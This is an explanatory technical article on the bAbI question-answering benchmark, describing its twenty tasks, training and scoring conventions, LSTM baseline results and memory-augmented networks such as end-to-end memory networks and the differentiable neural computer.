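# Shallow recurrent memory networks on the bAbI question-answering tasks, and what high scores show about language understanding

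## The bAbI tasks and what passing them was meant to show

The bAbI tasks are twenty sets of short, computer-generated stories and questions about them. Facebook AI Research published them in 2015 as a minimum test for machine-learning systems meant to understand text. Each set tests one skill, such as chaining two facts, counting, or working out whom a pronoun refers to, and most answers are a single word. Any adult who reads English can answer the questions. The recurrent neural networks of the time answered about half of them correctly. Similar networks with an added memory soon answered nearly all of them correctly, and some readers took this improvement as a sign that the networks had begun to reason about what they read, or even to comprehend it.

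Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced the bAbI tasks in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* because they found the results of existing tests hard to interpret. One such test, MCTest, has 660 stories with questions, and a single question may require resolving a pronoun, making a deduction and knowing something about everyday life. When a system answers wrongly, nobody can tell which of these abilities it lacked. The best systems on such tests also relied on hand-made patterns and statistics from very large collections of text, and Weston and colleagues doubted that these systems understood language at all. They based their solution on software testing, where programmers write many small tests that each check one behavior.

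### From a simulated world to a story

A program generates the stories by simulating a small world, much like that of a text adventure game, and turning its events into English. The world contains people, places and objects. A person has a location, may carry things and may be hungry or tired. An object has a size and a color, and some objects are edible. A place has neighbors to the north, east and so on. People act through commands such as *go*, *get*, *drop*, *give* and *put in*. The program allows only actions that make sense, so nobody can pick up an object that someone already has, drop something they aren't holding, or walk to a place that isn't connected to where they are. Some characters follow rules; for example, a hungry one may look for food. Otherwise the program picks valid actions at random.

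Each task uses only the actions it needs, so task 1 uses only *go*, while task 2 adds *get* and *drop*. The simulation produces a list of commands such as "joe go playground" and "joe get football", which a simple grammar turns into sentences with some variety of wording. For example, *get* becomes "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and in the task on pronouns "he" can replace "Daniel". The vocabulary has about 150 words, though Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, counted 177 in the version they used. A task typically has 4 people, 6 places and 3 objects. The sentences are short, with little nesting.

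Since the program knows the state of its world, it can compute the true answer to any question. It can also tell which sentences the answer rests on. The public generator is a rewrite of the original code, and according to its README, *bAbI tasks*, the program keeps a running record of what a reader of the story could know. Suppose the record has John in the kitchen, and in the next sentence John grabs the milk. The program then adds that the milk is in the kitchen too, and notes which sentences gave it that information. The record also obeys some basic logic: a person in the garden is not in the kitchen. The sentences that a reader needs for the answer are the *supporting facts* of the question, and the data files list them by line number. (The rewrite cannot reproduce the 2015 stories exactly, though its developers report very similar results with it.)

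A complete story from task 2 appears in *Question answering on the Facebook bAbi dataset using recurrent neural networks*, a post on Smerity.com. The right-hand column here tracks what a reader knows about the football.

| Line | Text | The football |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | John moved to the bedroom. | Not yet in the story |
| 2 | Mary grabbed the football there. | Mary has it (supporting fact) |
| 3 | Sandra journeyed to the bedroom. | No change |
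| 4 | Sandra went back to the hallway. | No change |
| 5 | Mary moved to the garden. | In the garden, with Mary |
| 6 | Mary journeyed to the office. | In the office, with Mary (supporting fact) |
| 7 | Where is the football? | Answer: office |

No sentence mentions both the football and the office, so a reader has to find out who took the football and then where that person went last. A reader who stops at Mary's first move, in line 5, will get the wrong answer. Lines 1, 3 and 4 are irrelevant.

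Other stories are much longer. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) measured twelve of the tasks and reported an average of 6 sentences and one supporting fact in task 1, about 15 sentences and two supporting facts in task 2, and about 52 sentences and three supporting facts in task 3. Task 3 therefore requires one more supporting fact than task 2, but its stories are also more than three times as long. A network that fails task 3 may have trouble with combining the facts, with the length of the story, or with both.

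### The twenty tasks

The examples in the table shorten the samples that Weston and colleagues give.

| No. | Task | What the reader has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single supporting fact | Find a person's location in one sentence | Where is John? *Playground* |
| 2 | Two supporting facts | Find an object through the person who took it | Where is the football? *Playground* |
| 3 | Three supporting facts | Recall an object's earlier location | Where was the apple before the kitchen? *Office* |
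| 4 | Two-argument relations | Tell subject from object by word order | What is the bedroom north of? *Bathroom* |
| 5 | Three-argument relations | Keep giver, gift and receiver apart | Who did Fred give the cake to? *Bill* |
| 6 | Yes/no questions | Check a statement against one fact | Is John in the classroom? *No* |
| 7 | Counting | Track what a person picks up and drops | How many objects is Daniel holding? *Two* |
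| 8 | Lists and sets | Name everything a person holds | What is Daniel holding? *Milk, football* |
| 9 | Simple negation | Use "is no longer in" | Is Fred in the office? *No* |
| 10 | Indefinite knowledge | Use "either … or" | Is John in the classroom? *Maybe* |
| 11 | Basic coreference | Link "he" to the nearest person | Where is Daniel? *Studio* |
| 12 | Conjunction | Split "Mary and Jeff" into two people | Where is Mary? *Kitchen* |
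| 13 | Compound coreference | Link "they" to a pair | Where is Daniel? *Garden* |
| 14 | Time | Order events by "yesterday" or "this evening" | Where did Julie go after the park? *Cinema* |
| 15 | Basic deduction | Apply a rule about a kind to one member | Sheep fear wolves. What does Gertrude the sheep fear? *Wolves* |
| 16 | Basic induction | Carry a property from one member to another | Lily the swan is white. What color is Greg the swan? *White* |
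| 17 | Positional reasoning | Combine "above" and "to the right of" | Is the red square to the left of the triangle? *Yes* |
| 18 | Size reasoning | Chain comparisons of size | Will the box of chocolates fit in the suitcase? *Yes* |
| 19 | Path finding | Work out a route from compass directions | How do you go from den to kitchen? *West, north* |
| 20 | Agents' motivations | Connect a state such as hunger with an action | Why did John go to the kitchen? *Hungry* |

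The tasks are only partly independent of one another, although Weston and colleagues wanted to make them as independent as possible. They list yes/no questions as a prerequisite for negation, positional reasoning and size reasoning, so a model that cannot handle "yes" and "no" will fail several tasks for the same reason. Some tasks also test less than their names suggest. In the induction task, for example, a model gives one swan the color of another. A typical task has three objects, so a network can pass the counting task without counting very high.

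The bAbI paper points out a *shortcut* in task 5, a rule that yields right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. If Mary gave the cake to Fred and the question is who gave it to him, a model can simply name the person the question leaves out. The paper therefore rates "Who gave the milk?", which names nobody, as potentially the hardest question in that task.

### How researchers train and score a model

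A model learns each task from examples and then answers questions about stories it has not seen. Weston and colleagues used 1,000 questions per task for training and another 1,000 for testing. A larger release has 10,000 training questions per task, and published results use either the *1k* or the *10k* setting. These figures count questions, and one story can have several. For the 1k setting, the dataset's card on Hugging Face, *Question Answering*, lists 200 training stories for task 1 and 1,000 for path finding. The sample it prints for task 1 has a question after every second sentence.

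The difference between 1k and 10k training questions matters because Weston and colleagues counted learning from few examples as part of the test. They reasoned that a system that generalizes well should learn quickly. Their best model needed 5,000 questions to pass the task on lists and 10,000 to pass counting, and they recorded both as failures. A pass on counting after training on 10k questions therefore meets an easier standard than the original.

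Models also differ in how much supervision they get in training. Under *weak supervision*, a model learns from stories, questions and answers alone. Under *strong supervision*, the training data also mark the supporting facts, so for the story above the model would learn to pick out lines 2 and 6 as well as to answer "office". Neither kind of model gets these marks at test time. Weston and colleagues treat the strongly supervised score as an upper bound on what the same kind of model could do with weak supervision, and they concede that such labels can't usually be expected in practice.

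Researchers can also choose between training a separate model for each task and *joint training*, in which one model learns all twenty. A model trained only on task 1 gets only questions that ask where somebody is, so, unlike a jointly trained model, it doesn't need to work out what kind of thing each question asks for.

A model *passes* a task if it answers at least 95% of the test questions correctly. Weston and colleagues call both this threshold and the figure of 1,000 training questions arbitrary. Most papers summarize their results with the number of tasks passed and the average accuracy over all twenty. The average needs some care because guessing works better on some tasks than on others. Random guessing gets about half of the plain yes/no questions right, but only about one in six when the answer is one of six places.

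Published scores often describe the best of several attempts. A training run starts from random numbers, set by a *seed*, and the choice of seed can determine whether the run ends well or badly. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that their network could fail outright on a task with one seed and not with another. They trained each model ten times and kept the run with the lowest error on the training data. That is a reasonable way to find a good network, but readers learn little from it about how a typical run turns out.

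The test stories are also less new than "unseen" suggests. Tamari and colleagues stress that the same script generates a task's training and test stories, with the same kinds of event, sentence and question. Some test items even repeat training items exactly. A search of the 1k data, reported in the Smerity.com post, found that 124 of the 933 distinct test items in task 4, about 13%, also occur in the training set. Task 17 has only 627 distinct items among its 1,000 training items. Most tasks have no reported overlap between training and test items, so repeats cannot explain high scores across all the tasks, but they do make task 4 slightly easier to pass.

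### Recurrent networks, external memory and "shallow"

The Stanford lecture slides *RNNs and LSTMs* define a *recurrent network* as any neural network whose connections contain a cycle, so that the value of some unit depends on its own earlier outputs. In practice, the network reads a text one word at a time, computing a new *state*, a fixed-length list of numbers, from each word and the previous state. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the most common kind in work on bAbI, adds gates that control what the state keeps, takes in and outputs.

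The football story shows the weakness of this design. The network reads that Mary grabbed the football before it receives the question, and nothing it has read so far indicates that the football will matter and John's move will not. The state therefore has to store everything the question might be about. Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) argued in *Memory Networks* that the state is typically too small for this and mixes its contents together, so individual facts are not preserved accurately. They noted that recurrent networks have difficulty even repeating a sequence they have just read.

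Their remedy was an *external memory*, a set of slots separate from the network's state, with each sentence of the story stored in its own slot. The network can then look up sentences after it has seen the question. In their example, Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk there and goes to the bathroom. When asked where the milk is, the network compares the question with every stored sentence and retrieves "Joe left the milk". It then searches again using both the question and that sentence, and retrieves the sentence in which Joe travels to the office. Each lookup is called a *hop*.

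The 2014 network picked a single best sentence at each hop, and its training required labels for the supporting facts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the need for the labels by making the choice gradual. Their network turns the question into a vector *u* and each sentence *i* into two vectors, *m*ᵢ for finding it and *c*ᵢ for reading it. One hop then takes three steps:

- weights: *p*ᵢ = softmax(*u* · *m*ᵢ)
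- what the network reads: *o* = Σ *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ
- the new query: *u* + *o*

The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the network's *attention*. A sentence with a weight near one supplies almost everything the network reads. Because small changes in the vectors cause small changes in the answer, the training procedure can trace an error in the answer back through every hop and adjust the vectors, without anyone labeling the relevant sentences.

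This network is recurrent in a slightly unusual sense, because it carries *u* from hop to hop rather than a state from word to word. Sukhbaatar and colleagues show that if all hops share the same parameters, the whole amounts to a recurrent network that reads its memory a few times before it answers. Other designs keep an LSTM as the *controller*, the part that selects what to read from the memory and what to write to it.

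All of these networks are *shallow*, meaning they have one or a few layers of processing between input and output. The simple baseline in the Smerity.com post has one recurrent network for the story, one for the question and a single layer on top that picks the answer. The standard model of Sukhbaatar and colleagues makes three hops, with vectors of 20 numbers when it trains on one task and 50 when it trains on all of them. For comparison, the language model in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) has 48 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. "Shallow" refers only to the number of layers, not to the number of steps or the depth of understanding. Even a one-layer recurrent network goes through hundreds of steps on a long story.

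### The prerequisite argument

Weston and colleagues claimed only that their tasks are a prerequisite for full language understanding and reasoning. If they are right, any system that fully understands text can learn to pass the tasks, so a system that cannot learn to pass them lacks full understanding. Passing them is not enough to show that a system understands text.

"Towards AI-Complete Question Answering" argues that a model that fails one of the tasks will likely fail on real-world tasks that require the same kind of reasoning. Much in the tasks' design supports this. The stories contain no noise, a person can score 100%, and the training set is supposed to contain whatever common sense the test set requires, so a failure cannot be blamed on missing background knowledge. Failures in the paper's own experiments also helped identify what the models lacked. The researchers were surprised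 when the original memory network got 47% on yes/no questions. They traced the problem to its linear function for scoring candidate answers, which could not represent a three-way match between the question, the fact and the word "yes" or "no". With a nonlinear function, the score rose to 100%. Positional reasoning and path finding remained unsolved even with 10,000 training examples, and the researchers concluded that such tasks need a general search procedure, which none of their models had.

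Still, a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. The original memory network could produce only one word per answer, so it could not have named two objects or given a two-step route, however well it understood the story. A bad random seed or a very long story can also make a model fail. The word "likely" in the paper's claim allows for such cases, and anyone inferring a missing skill from a low score has to rule them out.

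Weston and colleagues state that a learner which solves the tasks "is not necessarily close to full reasoning". They add that a method that does well on all twenty should still prove useful on real data, which the tasks complement but do not replace. Anyone who cites a high bAbI score as proof of language understanding is therefore claiming more than they did.

One might draw a weaker conclusion from success, that a model that passes the coreference task can at least resolve simple pronouns. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* is less guarded here. It says that success or failure on any task should "unequivocally" provide feedback on a system's capabilities, and it describes the tasks as measuring understanding. A pass can show this much only if there is no easier way to pass, and the paper's own remark about task 5 already describes one. It would also have to be clear how far the skill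 extends, since a network might score 100% while reliably resolving "he" only in sentences about people who walk from room to room.

"Towards AI-Complete Question Answering" presents the tasks as a test of learning methods, so how a system passes them also matters. A programmer might write solutions by hand, or a large existing question-answering system such as Cyc might do well, but neither would be learning to solve the tasks. Although the stories are artificial, Weston and his colleagues believed that the mechanisms a system needs to learn the solutions are part of the key to understanding text. They therefore set a strict target of a general method that learns the tasks from weak supervision and at most 1,000 training questions per task. No known method met that target at the time.

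The tasks depend less on English than the word "understanding" suggests. "Towards AI-Complete Question Answering" gives its primary goal as finding models that can learn to detect and combine patterns in sequences of symbols. It uses English to make the tasks and results easier for people to interpret, and suggests that one might remove the words and reason over bare symbols instead. The public generator has a setting that does roughly this, printing lines such as "H teleport N", and one release of the data scrambles the letters of every word. If a model can learn the tasks equally well in that form, it has learned at most how to do the reasoning and how to decode 150 words.

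Weston and colleagues expected other researchers to add harder tasks to the original twenty, perhaps designed to break the models that had succeeded, and released the simulator so that they could. They also envisaged tests that would combine the separate skills. But Tamari and colleagues found in 2021 that bAbI had largely stayed the same, in part because a hard-coded script generates each task and offers few ways to adjust the difficulty or combine skills. Researchers were still using the original twenty tasks to evaluate new designs.

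## Scores of a plain LSTM

A plain LSTM has no external memory, so it can store what it has read only in its state. Researchers used its scores on the bAbI tasks as the baseline for later networks.

### How an LSTM reads a story

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from word to word. The *cell state* *c* stores information, and the *output* *h* is the part that the rest of the network can use. At step *t* the network reads a word, as a vector *x*ₜ, and updates both lists. The equations below follow Velici and Prügel-Bennett (2021), in *RotLSTM*, without the extra step that they add:

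- forget gate: *f*ₜ = σ(*W*₁[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₁)
- input gate: *i*ₜ = σ(*W*₂[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₂)
- proposed content: *g*ₜ = tanh(*W*₃[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₃)
- cell state: *c*ₜ = *f*ₜ ∘ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ∘ *g*ₜ
- output gate: *o*ₜ = σ(*W*₄[*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ] + *b*₄)
- output: *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ ∘ tanh(*c*ₜ)

Training sets the weights *W* and the biases *b*. σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so each number in the cell state, called a *cell*, has its own gates. A forget gate near 1 keeps a cell's old value, and an input gate near 1 lets new content in.

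Take the story "Mary grabbed the football. Mary went to the office. John went to the garden." The question comes last: "Where is the football?" Suppose, for illustration, that one cell stands for "Mary is in the office", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. (A trained network need not divide up its state so neatly.)

| Text just read | Gates of this cell | Value of this cell | What the whole state must hold |
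|---|---|---|---|
| Mary grabbed the football. | *f* ≈ 1, *i* ≈ 0 | 0 | Mary has the football |
| Mary went to the office. | *f* ≈ 0, *i* ≈ 1 at "office" | 1 | The same, and Mary is in the office |
| John went to the garden. | *f* ≈ 1, *i* ≈ 0 | 1 | The same, and John is in the garden |

The gates depend only on the current word and the previous output, so the cell can switch on at "office" only if other cells carry the information that the sentence is about Mary and that she is moving. When the question arrives, the network has to link the football to Mary and Mary to the office, so it must have kept both facts until then. It also had to keep John's location, because the question was not yet available while it was processing the story.

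The forget gate affects learning as well as storage. At every word the network multiplies the old cell value by *f*, and during training the error signal sent back through the cell shrinks by the same factor. In the task 2 story quoted earlier, 21 words follow the sentence in which Mary grabs the football. With *f* at 0.99 throughout, 81% of the stored value is left at the end of the story. With *f* at 0.5, roughly where an untrained gate with no bias starts, about one two-millionth is left, and almost no error signal gets back to the football sentence. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, mention the usual remedy of starting the gates with a large bias so that the cell keeps its contents from the beginning of training.

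### The 2015 baseline

Weston and colleagues trained LSTMs in the 1k setting, with answers as the only supervision. The LSTMs averaged 49% accuracy over the twenty tasks and passed none. They scored highest on compound coreference (task 13), at 94%, and lowest on path finding (task 19), at 8%. They scored 20% on each of tasks 2 and 3.

The LSTM did no better than guessing on six of the twenty tasks, which its average score does not show. Guessing gets about 17% on tasks 2 and 3. The LSTM scored between 48% and 52% on yes/no questions, positional reasoning and size reasoning, where every answer is "yes" or "no". Its 8% on path finding is also what chance would give, because there are 12 possible routes if a route has two steps and never doubles back. The scores on these six tasks are no evidence that the network learned anything beyond the form of the answer.

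For comparison, the same researchers built a much cruder system, an N-gram classifier. It takes the story sentences that share at least one word with the question and breaks them into *N-grams*, short runs of neighboring words. It pools these without recording the order of the sentences. A linear classifier then gives each N-gram a learned weight for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The system averaged 34% and also passed no tasks. Its best score was 76%, on agents' motivations (task 20).

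The LSTM's 15-point lead is less impressive than it looks because the classifier was a weak baseline. The classifier scored 2% on task 2, less than a program would score by always naming the most common place. It could output only one word, so it scored 0% on path finding. Yet it beat the LSTM by 20 points on basic induction (43% against 23%) and by a few points on counting. The LSTM's scores are also close to those of networks given the story but not the question, as a later section shows.

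### More training data and joint training

With ten times as many training questions (the 10k setting), the LSTM improved much on some tasks and not at all on others. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a separate network for each task and reported an average accuracy of 63.6%. Their LSTM passed four tasks (1, 4, 5 and 20). They reported a single figure per task and did not show how results varied across random seeds.

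Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, also used the 10k training sets, but trained one LSTM on all twenty tasks jointly. They ran it 15 times and reported both the best run and the average, so their figures are the most informative of those compared here. The best run reached 72.0% and passed three tasks. It was not an outlier, since the average was 71.3% with a spread of only half a point.

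The table converts all error rates to accuracies, in percent. The last column gives the averages of the 15 runs.

| Task | N-gram, 1k (Weston and colleagues) | LSTM, 1k (Weston and colleagues) | LSTM, 10k, one per task (Sukhbaatar and colleagues) | LSTM, 10k, joint (Rae and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Single supporting fact | 36 | 50 | 100.0 | 69.1 |
| 2 Two supporting facts | 2 | 20 | 18.1 | 42.6 |
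| 3 Three supporting facts | 7 | 20 | 16.9 | 47.0 |
| 4 Two-argument relations | 50 | 61 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| 5 Three-argument relations | 20 | 70 | 98.8 | 95.1 |
| 6 Yes/no questions | 49 | 48 | 48.2 | 81.2 |
| 7 Counting | 52 | 49 | 75.1 | 81.8 |
| 8 Lists and sets | 40 | 45 | 65.9 | 79.1 |
| 9 Simple negation | 62 | 64 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| 10 Indefinite knowledge | 45 | 44 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| 11 Basic coreference | 29 | 72 | 89.7 | 84.1 |
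| 12 Conjunction | 9 | 74 | 76.6 | 93.0 |
| 13 Compound coreference | 26 | 94 | 93.9 | 90.9 |
| 14 Time | 19 | 27 | 19.0 | 43.0 |
| 15 Basic deduction | 20 | 21 | 21.3 | 51.9 |
| 16 Basic induction | 43 | 23 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| 17 Positional reasoning | 46 | 51 | 49.9 | 59.2 |
| 18 Size reasoning | 52 | 52 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| 19 Path finding | 0 | 8 | 9.7 | 25.6 |
| 20 Agents' motivations | 76 | 91 | 97.9 | 98.3 |
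| Average | 34 | 49 | 63.6 | 71.3 |

Two entries in the original tables look like mistakes, though neither changes the overall pattern of results. In their 1k results, Sukhbaatar and colleagues repeat the 2015 LSTM scores but give 62% for task 11 instead of the original 72%. Rae and colleagues list 99.4% on the same task for their best run, but the average and number of failures printed below it fit a score of about 92%.

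Task 1 went from 50% to 100% with more data, while tasks 2 and 3 stayed at the level of guessing. With joint training, the score on task 1 was much lower and the scores on tasks 2 and 3 were much higher, though 43% on task 2 is still far from a pass. The two groups used different code and settings, so joint training alone may not explain these differences.

Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, trained 20 networks of each kind jointly on all the bAbI tasks, using the 10k data. They also found that the LSTM did much worse than their own design, which had an external memory.

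### Is the state too small?

One explanation for these failures is that the LSTM's state is too small to hold the story, the concern that motivated external memories. We can check this for the bAbI stories by counting.

In a typical task, each of the 4 people is in one of 6 places. Each of the 3 objects is either with one of the people or lying in one of the places, so each object has 10 possible locations. This gives 6⁴ × 10³ = 1,296,000 different situations, which take about 20 bits to tell apart. Allowing for people and objects that the story has not yet placed raises this to about 22 bits. A state of 50 numbers could store the current situation using less than half a bit per number.

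Task 3 requires storing more information, because its questions are about where an object was earlier, and the current situation does not contain the answer. Instead of storing the whole story, the network could record, for each object and each place, where the object was before it last arrived there. That makes 18 entries with 6 possible values each (five other places or "nowhere yet"), or about 47 bits. Adding the current situation brings the total to under 70 bits, which is still less than one and a half bits per number.

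Experiments on capacity suggest that recurrent networks can store far more than this. Collins and colleagues gave networks a random input and tested how much of it they could recover from the state. After hundreds to thousands of tuning runs for each design and task, every common type of recurrent network could store roughly one real number per unit of its state. The researchers concluded that memory for past inputs is "not a practical limiting factor" on performance. Their test shows that the networks have the capacity, but it is easier than bAbI in one respect, since the network has to keep a single input rather than update a record at every sentence.

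They also found that networks without gates have slightly more capacity than LSTMs but are far harder to train. They attribute many published differences between designs to training.

Velici and Prügel-Bennett trained LSTMs with states of 6 to 50 numbers in the 1k setting. On tasks 1, 11, 12 and 13, accuracy stopped improving at a state size of 20 to 30. The size-reasoning task needed 40, and accuracy on the agents' motivations task kept improving up to 40 or 50. State size therefore matters somewhat, perhaps because a network that has not learned a compact way to store the facts needs more room for them. But accuracy on tasks 2, 3 and 14 remained poor.

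The model's design makes this failure more telling. One LSTM encodes the question, and the model attaches the resulting vector to every word of the story before a second LSTM processes it. The second LSTM therefore has the question about the football as input from the first word and can ignore the other objects. It has to track only four people and one object, which takes less than 14 bits, but it still does badly on task 2.

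The same paper compares the LSTM with the RotLSTM, which differs only in that it can rotate pairs of numbers in the cell state at each step. With 50 numbers in each network's state, average accuracy over ten runs rose from 70.3% with the LSTM to 90.5% with the RotLSTM on size reasoning, and from 62.7% to 76.7% on counting. The LSTM's state had enough room for better scores on both tasks, but the network did not learn to use it well. Adding storage does not guarantee success. In the experiments of Rae and colleagues, the neural Turing machine, an early network with an external memory, averaged 73.4%, barely above the LSTM.

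The main obstacle is learning what to store and how to retrieve it. In training, the network's only feedback is whether its one-word answer at the end was right. In task 3, that answer may depend on a sentence some 300 words earlier. Over that distance, a forget gate of 0.99 leaves 5% of a stored value, and one of 0.999 leaves 74%. The network must learn to keep its gates almost fully closed to irrelevant sentences before it has any evidence of which sentences are relevant.

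The network can also reduce its training error without learning any of this, by memorizing the answers. Collins and colleagues estimate that a recurrent network can store about 5 bits of information about its task in each trained parameter. An LSTM with 100 cells that reads 50-number word vectors has about 60,000 parameters, so it could store about 300,000 bits. The answers to 1,000 questions about six places amount to fewer than 3,000 bits. This capacity for memorization may be part of why task 1 needed more than 1,000 questions.

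LSTMs have had similar trouble outside bAbI. Graves and colleagues trained them to follow a path through a random network of points and labeled links. The best LSTM from an extensive search over settings averaged 37% on the first and easiest lesson, even with almost two million training examples.

### How much the set-up matters

The scores of a plain LSTM also depend on details unrelated to language. Smerity (2015), in *Epoch tuning through early stopping for bAbI RNN in Keras*, reimplemented the baseline in Keras, a Python library for neural networks, using the same 1k data. The LSTM averaged 54% over the twenty tasks, close to the original 49%. Scores on individual tasks changed much more. Size reasoning rose from 52% to 91% and counting from 49% to 76%, while three-argument relations fell from 70% to 47%. A recurrent network with no gates averaged 48% in the same code.

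On task 1 this LSTM got 51.2%, close to the published 50%. A score of 100% for the Keras version also circulates, but it does not come from the 2015 results. The example file in version 2.3.1 of the library, Keras' *babi_rnn.py*, lists 52.1% for task 1 and 37.0% for task 2, both from a GRU, a gated network somewhat simpler than the LSTM. Another copy of the file, *babi rnn*, lists 100% and 50% for these tasks and the same scores as the first for the tasks that follow. The difference may be due to a design change, since the 2.3.1 file processes the story and question separately, while the version that Velici and Prügel-Bennett adapted supplies the question with every word of the story. If so, changing when the network gets the question was enough to raise its task 1 score from 52.1% to 100%.

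Chance also affects the scores. Smerity's post on the Keras baseline, *Question answering on the Facebook bAbi dataset using recurrent neural networks*, noted the jump on size reasoning and reported many duplicate questions in that task's data. The random seed might explain the jump just as well. Over ten seeds, the LSTM of Velici and Prügel-Bennett averaged 70.3% on this task with a standard deviation of 20.8 points, about what would result if half the runs stayed near 50% and the other half reached 90%. On positional reasoning, by contrast, all ten runs scored 48.0%, probably because each network gave the same answer to every question.

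A single low score therefore shows only that one network, trained in one way on a certain number of examples, did not learn the task. The 50% on task 1 would have been poor evidence that LSTMs cannot find a person's location in a story, since an LSTM with more data answered every question correctly. The evidence against LSTMs is stronger on task 2, where they failed in all of these set-ups, including those with 10,000 training questions and the one that supplied the question early.

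Even when the network fails consistently, it is unclear which step went wrong. The network may have lost track of who took the football or where that person went, or it may have kept both facts and failed to connect them. Removing the irrelevant sentences can help narrow this down. According to the notes in Keras, recurrent networks can reach 100% on many tasks when given only the supporting facts, which suggests that story length and irrelevant sentences cause much of the difficulty. On task 2, however, a correct answer in this test doesn't show that a network can chain facts. There is only one place in the football story's two supporting sentences, the office, so a network can answer correctly by repeating it.

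## Scores of recurrent networks with an added memory

Ma and Principe point out in *A Taxonomy for Neural Memory Networks* (2018) that a plain LSTM erases the previous value of its cell state when it updates it. A network with an external memory can write the new fact to a separate slot. The best published results rose from three or four bAbI tasks passed without such a memory to all twenty with one. It is hard to tell how much the memory contributed to this improvement, because the networks also differ in how they encode sentences, how much data they trained on and how researchers picked the run to report.

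### The end-to-end memory network

Each hop of the end-to-end memory network compares a query vector *u* with the vectors of the stored sentences and adds what it reads to the query. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *Weakly Supervised Memory Networks*, an early version of their paper, described how to build these vectors from *embedding matrices*, which hold one column of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. In the simplest form, the vector for a text is the sum of the columns for its words:

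- query: *u* = Σⱼ *Bq*ⱼ, where *q*ⱼ is word *j* of the question
- vector for finding sentence *i*: *m*ᵢ = Σⱼ *Ax*ᵢⱼ, where *x*ᵢⱼ is word *j* of that sentence
- vector for reading it: *c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *Cx*ᵢⱼ
- answer: softmax(*W*(*u* + *o*)), where *o* is what the last hop read

Training adjusts *A*, *B*, *C* and *W* together.

In this example, the question is "Where is the football?" and the story has three sentences. Each vector has five numbers, which stand for the football, Mary's movements, John's movements, the office and the garden. The question gives the query (4, 0, 0, 0, 0). All the numbers in the example are hand-picked, and those of a trained network would be much harder to interpret.

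| Sentence | *m* | *c* | Weight in hop 1 | Weight in hop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary grabbed the football. | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (−4, 4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.965 | 0.023 |
| Mary went to the office. | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 4, 0) | 0.018 | 0.957 |
| John went to the garden. | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 4) | 0.018 | 0.020 |

In the first hop the match scores are 4, 0 and 0, so the first sentence gets a weight of *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + 2), or 0.965. Adding what the network reads to the query gives about (0.14, 3.86, 0, 0.07, 0.07). The query now represents mostly Mary's movements, with little left of the football. The office and the garden are still tied at 0.07, so a single hop can't determine which is the answer.

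In the second hop, the match scores are 0.14, 3.86 and 0, and the sentence about the office gets 96% of the weight. The final sum has 3.90 in the place for the office and 0.15 in the place for the garden. If *W* copies these two numbers, the softmax gives the office a probability of 98%.

The simple version ignores the order of the sentences. If Mary had gone to the kitchen before the office, both sentences about her movements would match the query equally well, and the network would read an even mixture of kitchen and office. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore add a learned vector to each *m*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ that depends only on how far the sentence is from the end of the story. If this raises the later sentence's match score by 2, that sentence gets *e*² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the earlier one. To keep the network from relying on exact distances, they also insert empty sentences at random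 during training, about one for every ten real ones.

Word order causes a similar problem, because "The kitchen is north of the garden" and "The garden is north of the kitchen" have the same sum. The remedy is to multiply number *k* in the column for word *j* by

*l*ₖⱼ = (1 − *j*/*J*) − (*k*/*d*)(1 − 2*j*/*J*),

where *J* is the number of words in the sentence and *d* the number of entries in the vector. In a three-word sentence with two-number vectors, the first word gets the factors 0.50 and 0.33 and the last word gets 0.50 and 1.00. Swapping the two words now changes the sum.

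The network is strictly recurrent only if every hop uses the same *A* and the same *C*. The update from hop to hop is then *u*ₖ₊₁ = *Hu*ₖ + *o*ₖ, where *H* is another learned matrix. By default, however, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used the *C* of one hop as the *A* of the next. These networks repeat the same operations with different matrices, so they are recurrent only in a loose sense.

### The differentiable neural computer

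The memory network stores whole sentences, up to the 50 most recent in the early version, and it cannot revise them. In the differentiable neural computer (DNC), Graves and colleagues let the network learn what to write and where. Its controller is an LSTM that receives one word at a time, together with whatever it read from the memory at the previous word. The controller's output then sets the terms of one write and several reads. With one row *M*[*i*] of the memory for each slot, the basic operations are:

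- content lookup: *w*[*i*] = softmax(*β* cos(*k*, *M*[*i*])), taken over all slots
- write: *M*[*i*] ← *M*[*i*] ∘ (1 − *w*[*i*]*e*) + *w*[*i*]*v*
- read: *r* = Σ *w*[*i*]*M*[*i*]

The controller supplies the search key *k*, the sharpness *β* of the search, the vector *e* that determines what to erase, and the new content *v*. Reads and writes have separate weights *w*.

Content lookup doesn't help much in finding an empty slot, so the DNC also tracks how much each slot is in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. A write raises a slot's usage, and the controller can lower it after a read. To allocate space, the DNC sorts the slots by usage and gives each one a weight of (1 − its usage) times the usages of all less-used slots. With usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so nearly all the weight goes to the least-used slot. The controller can mix these weights with those from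 content lookup, so it can revise an old entry instead of starting a new one.

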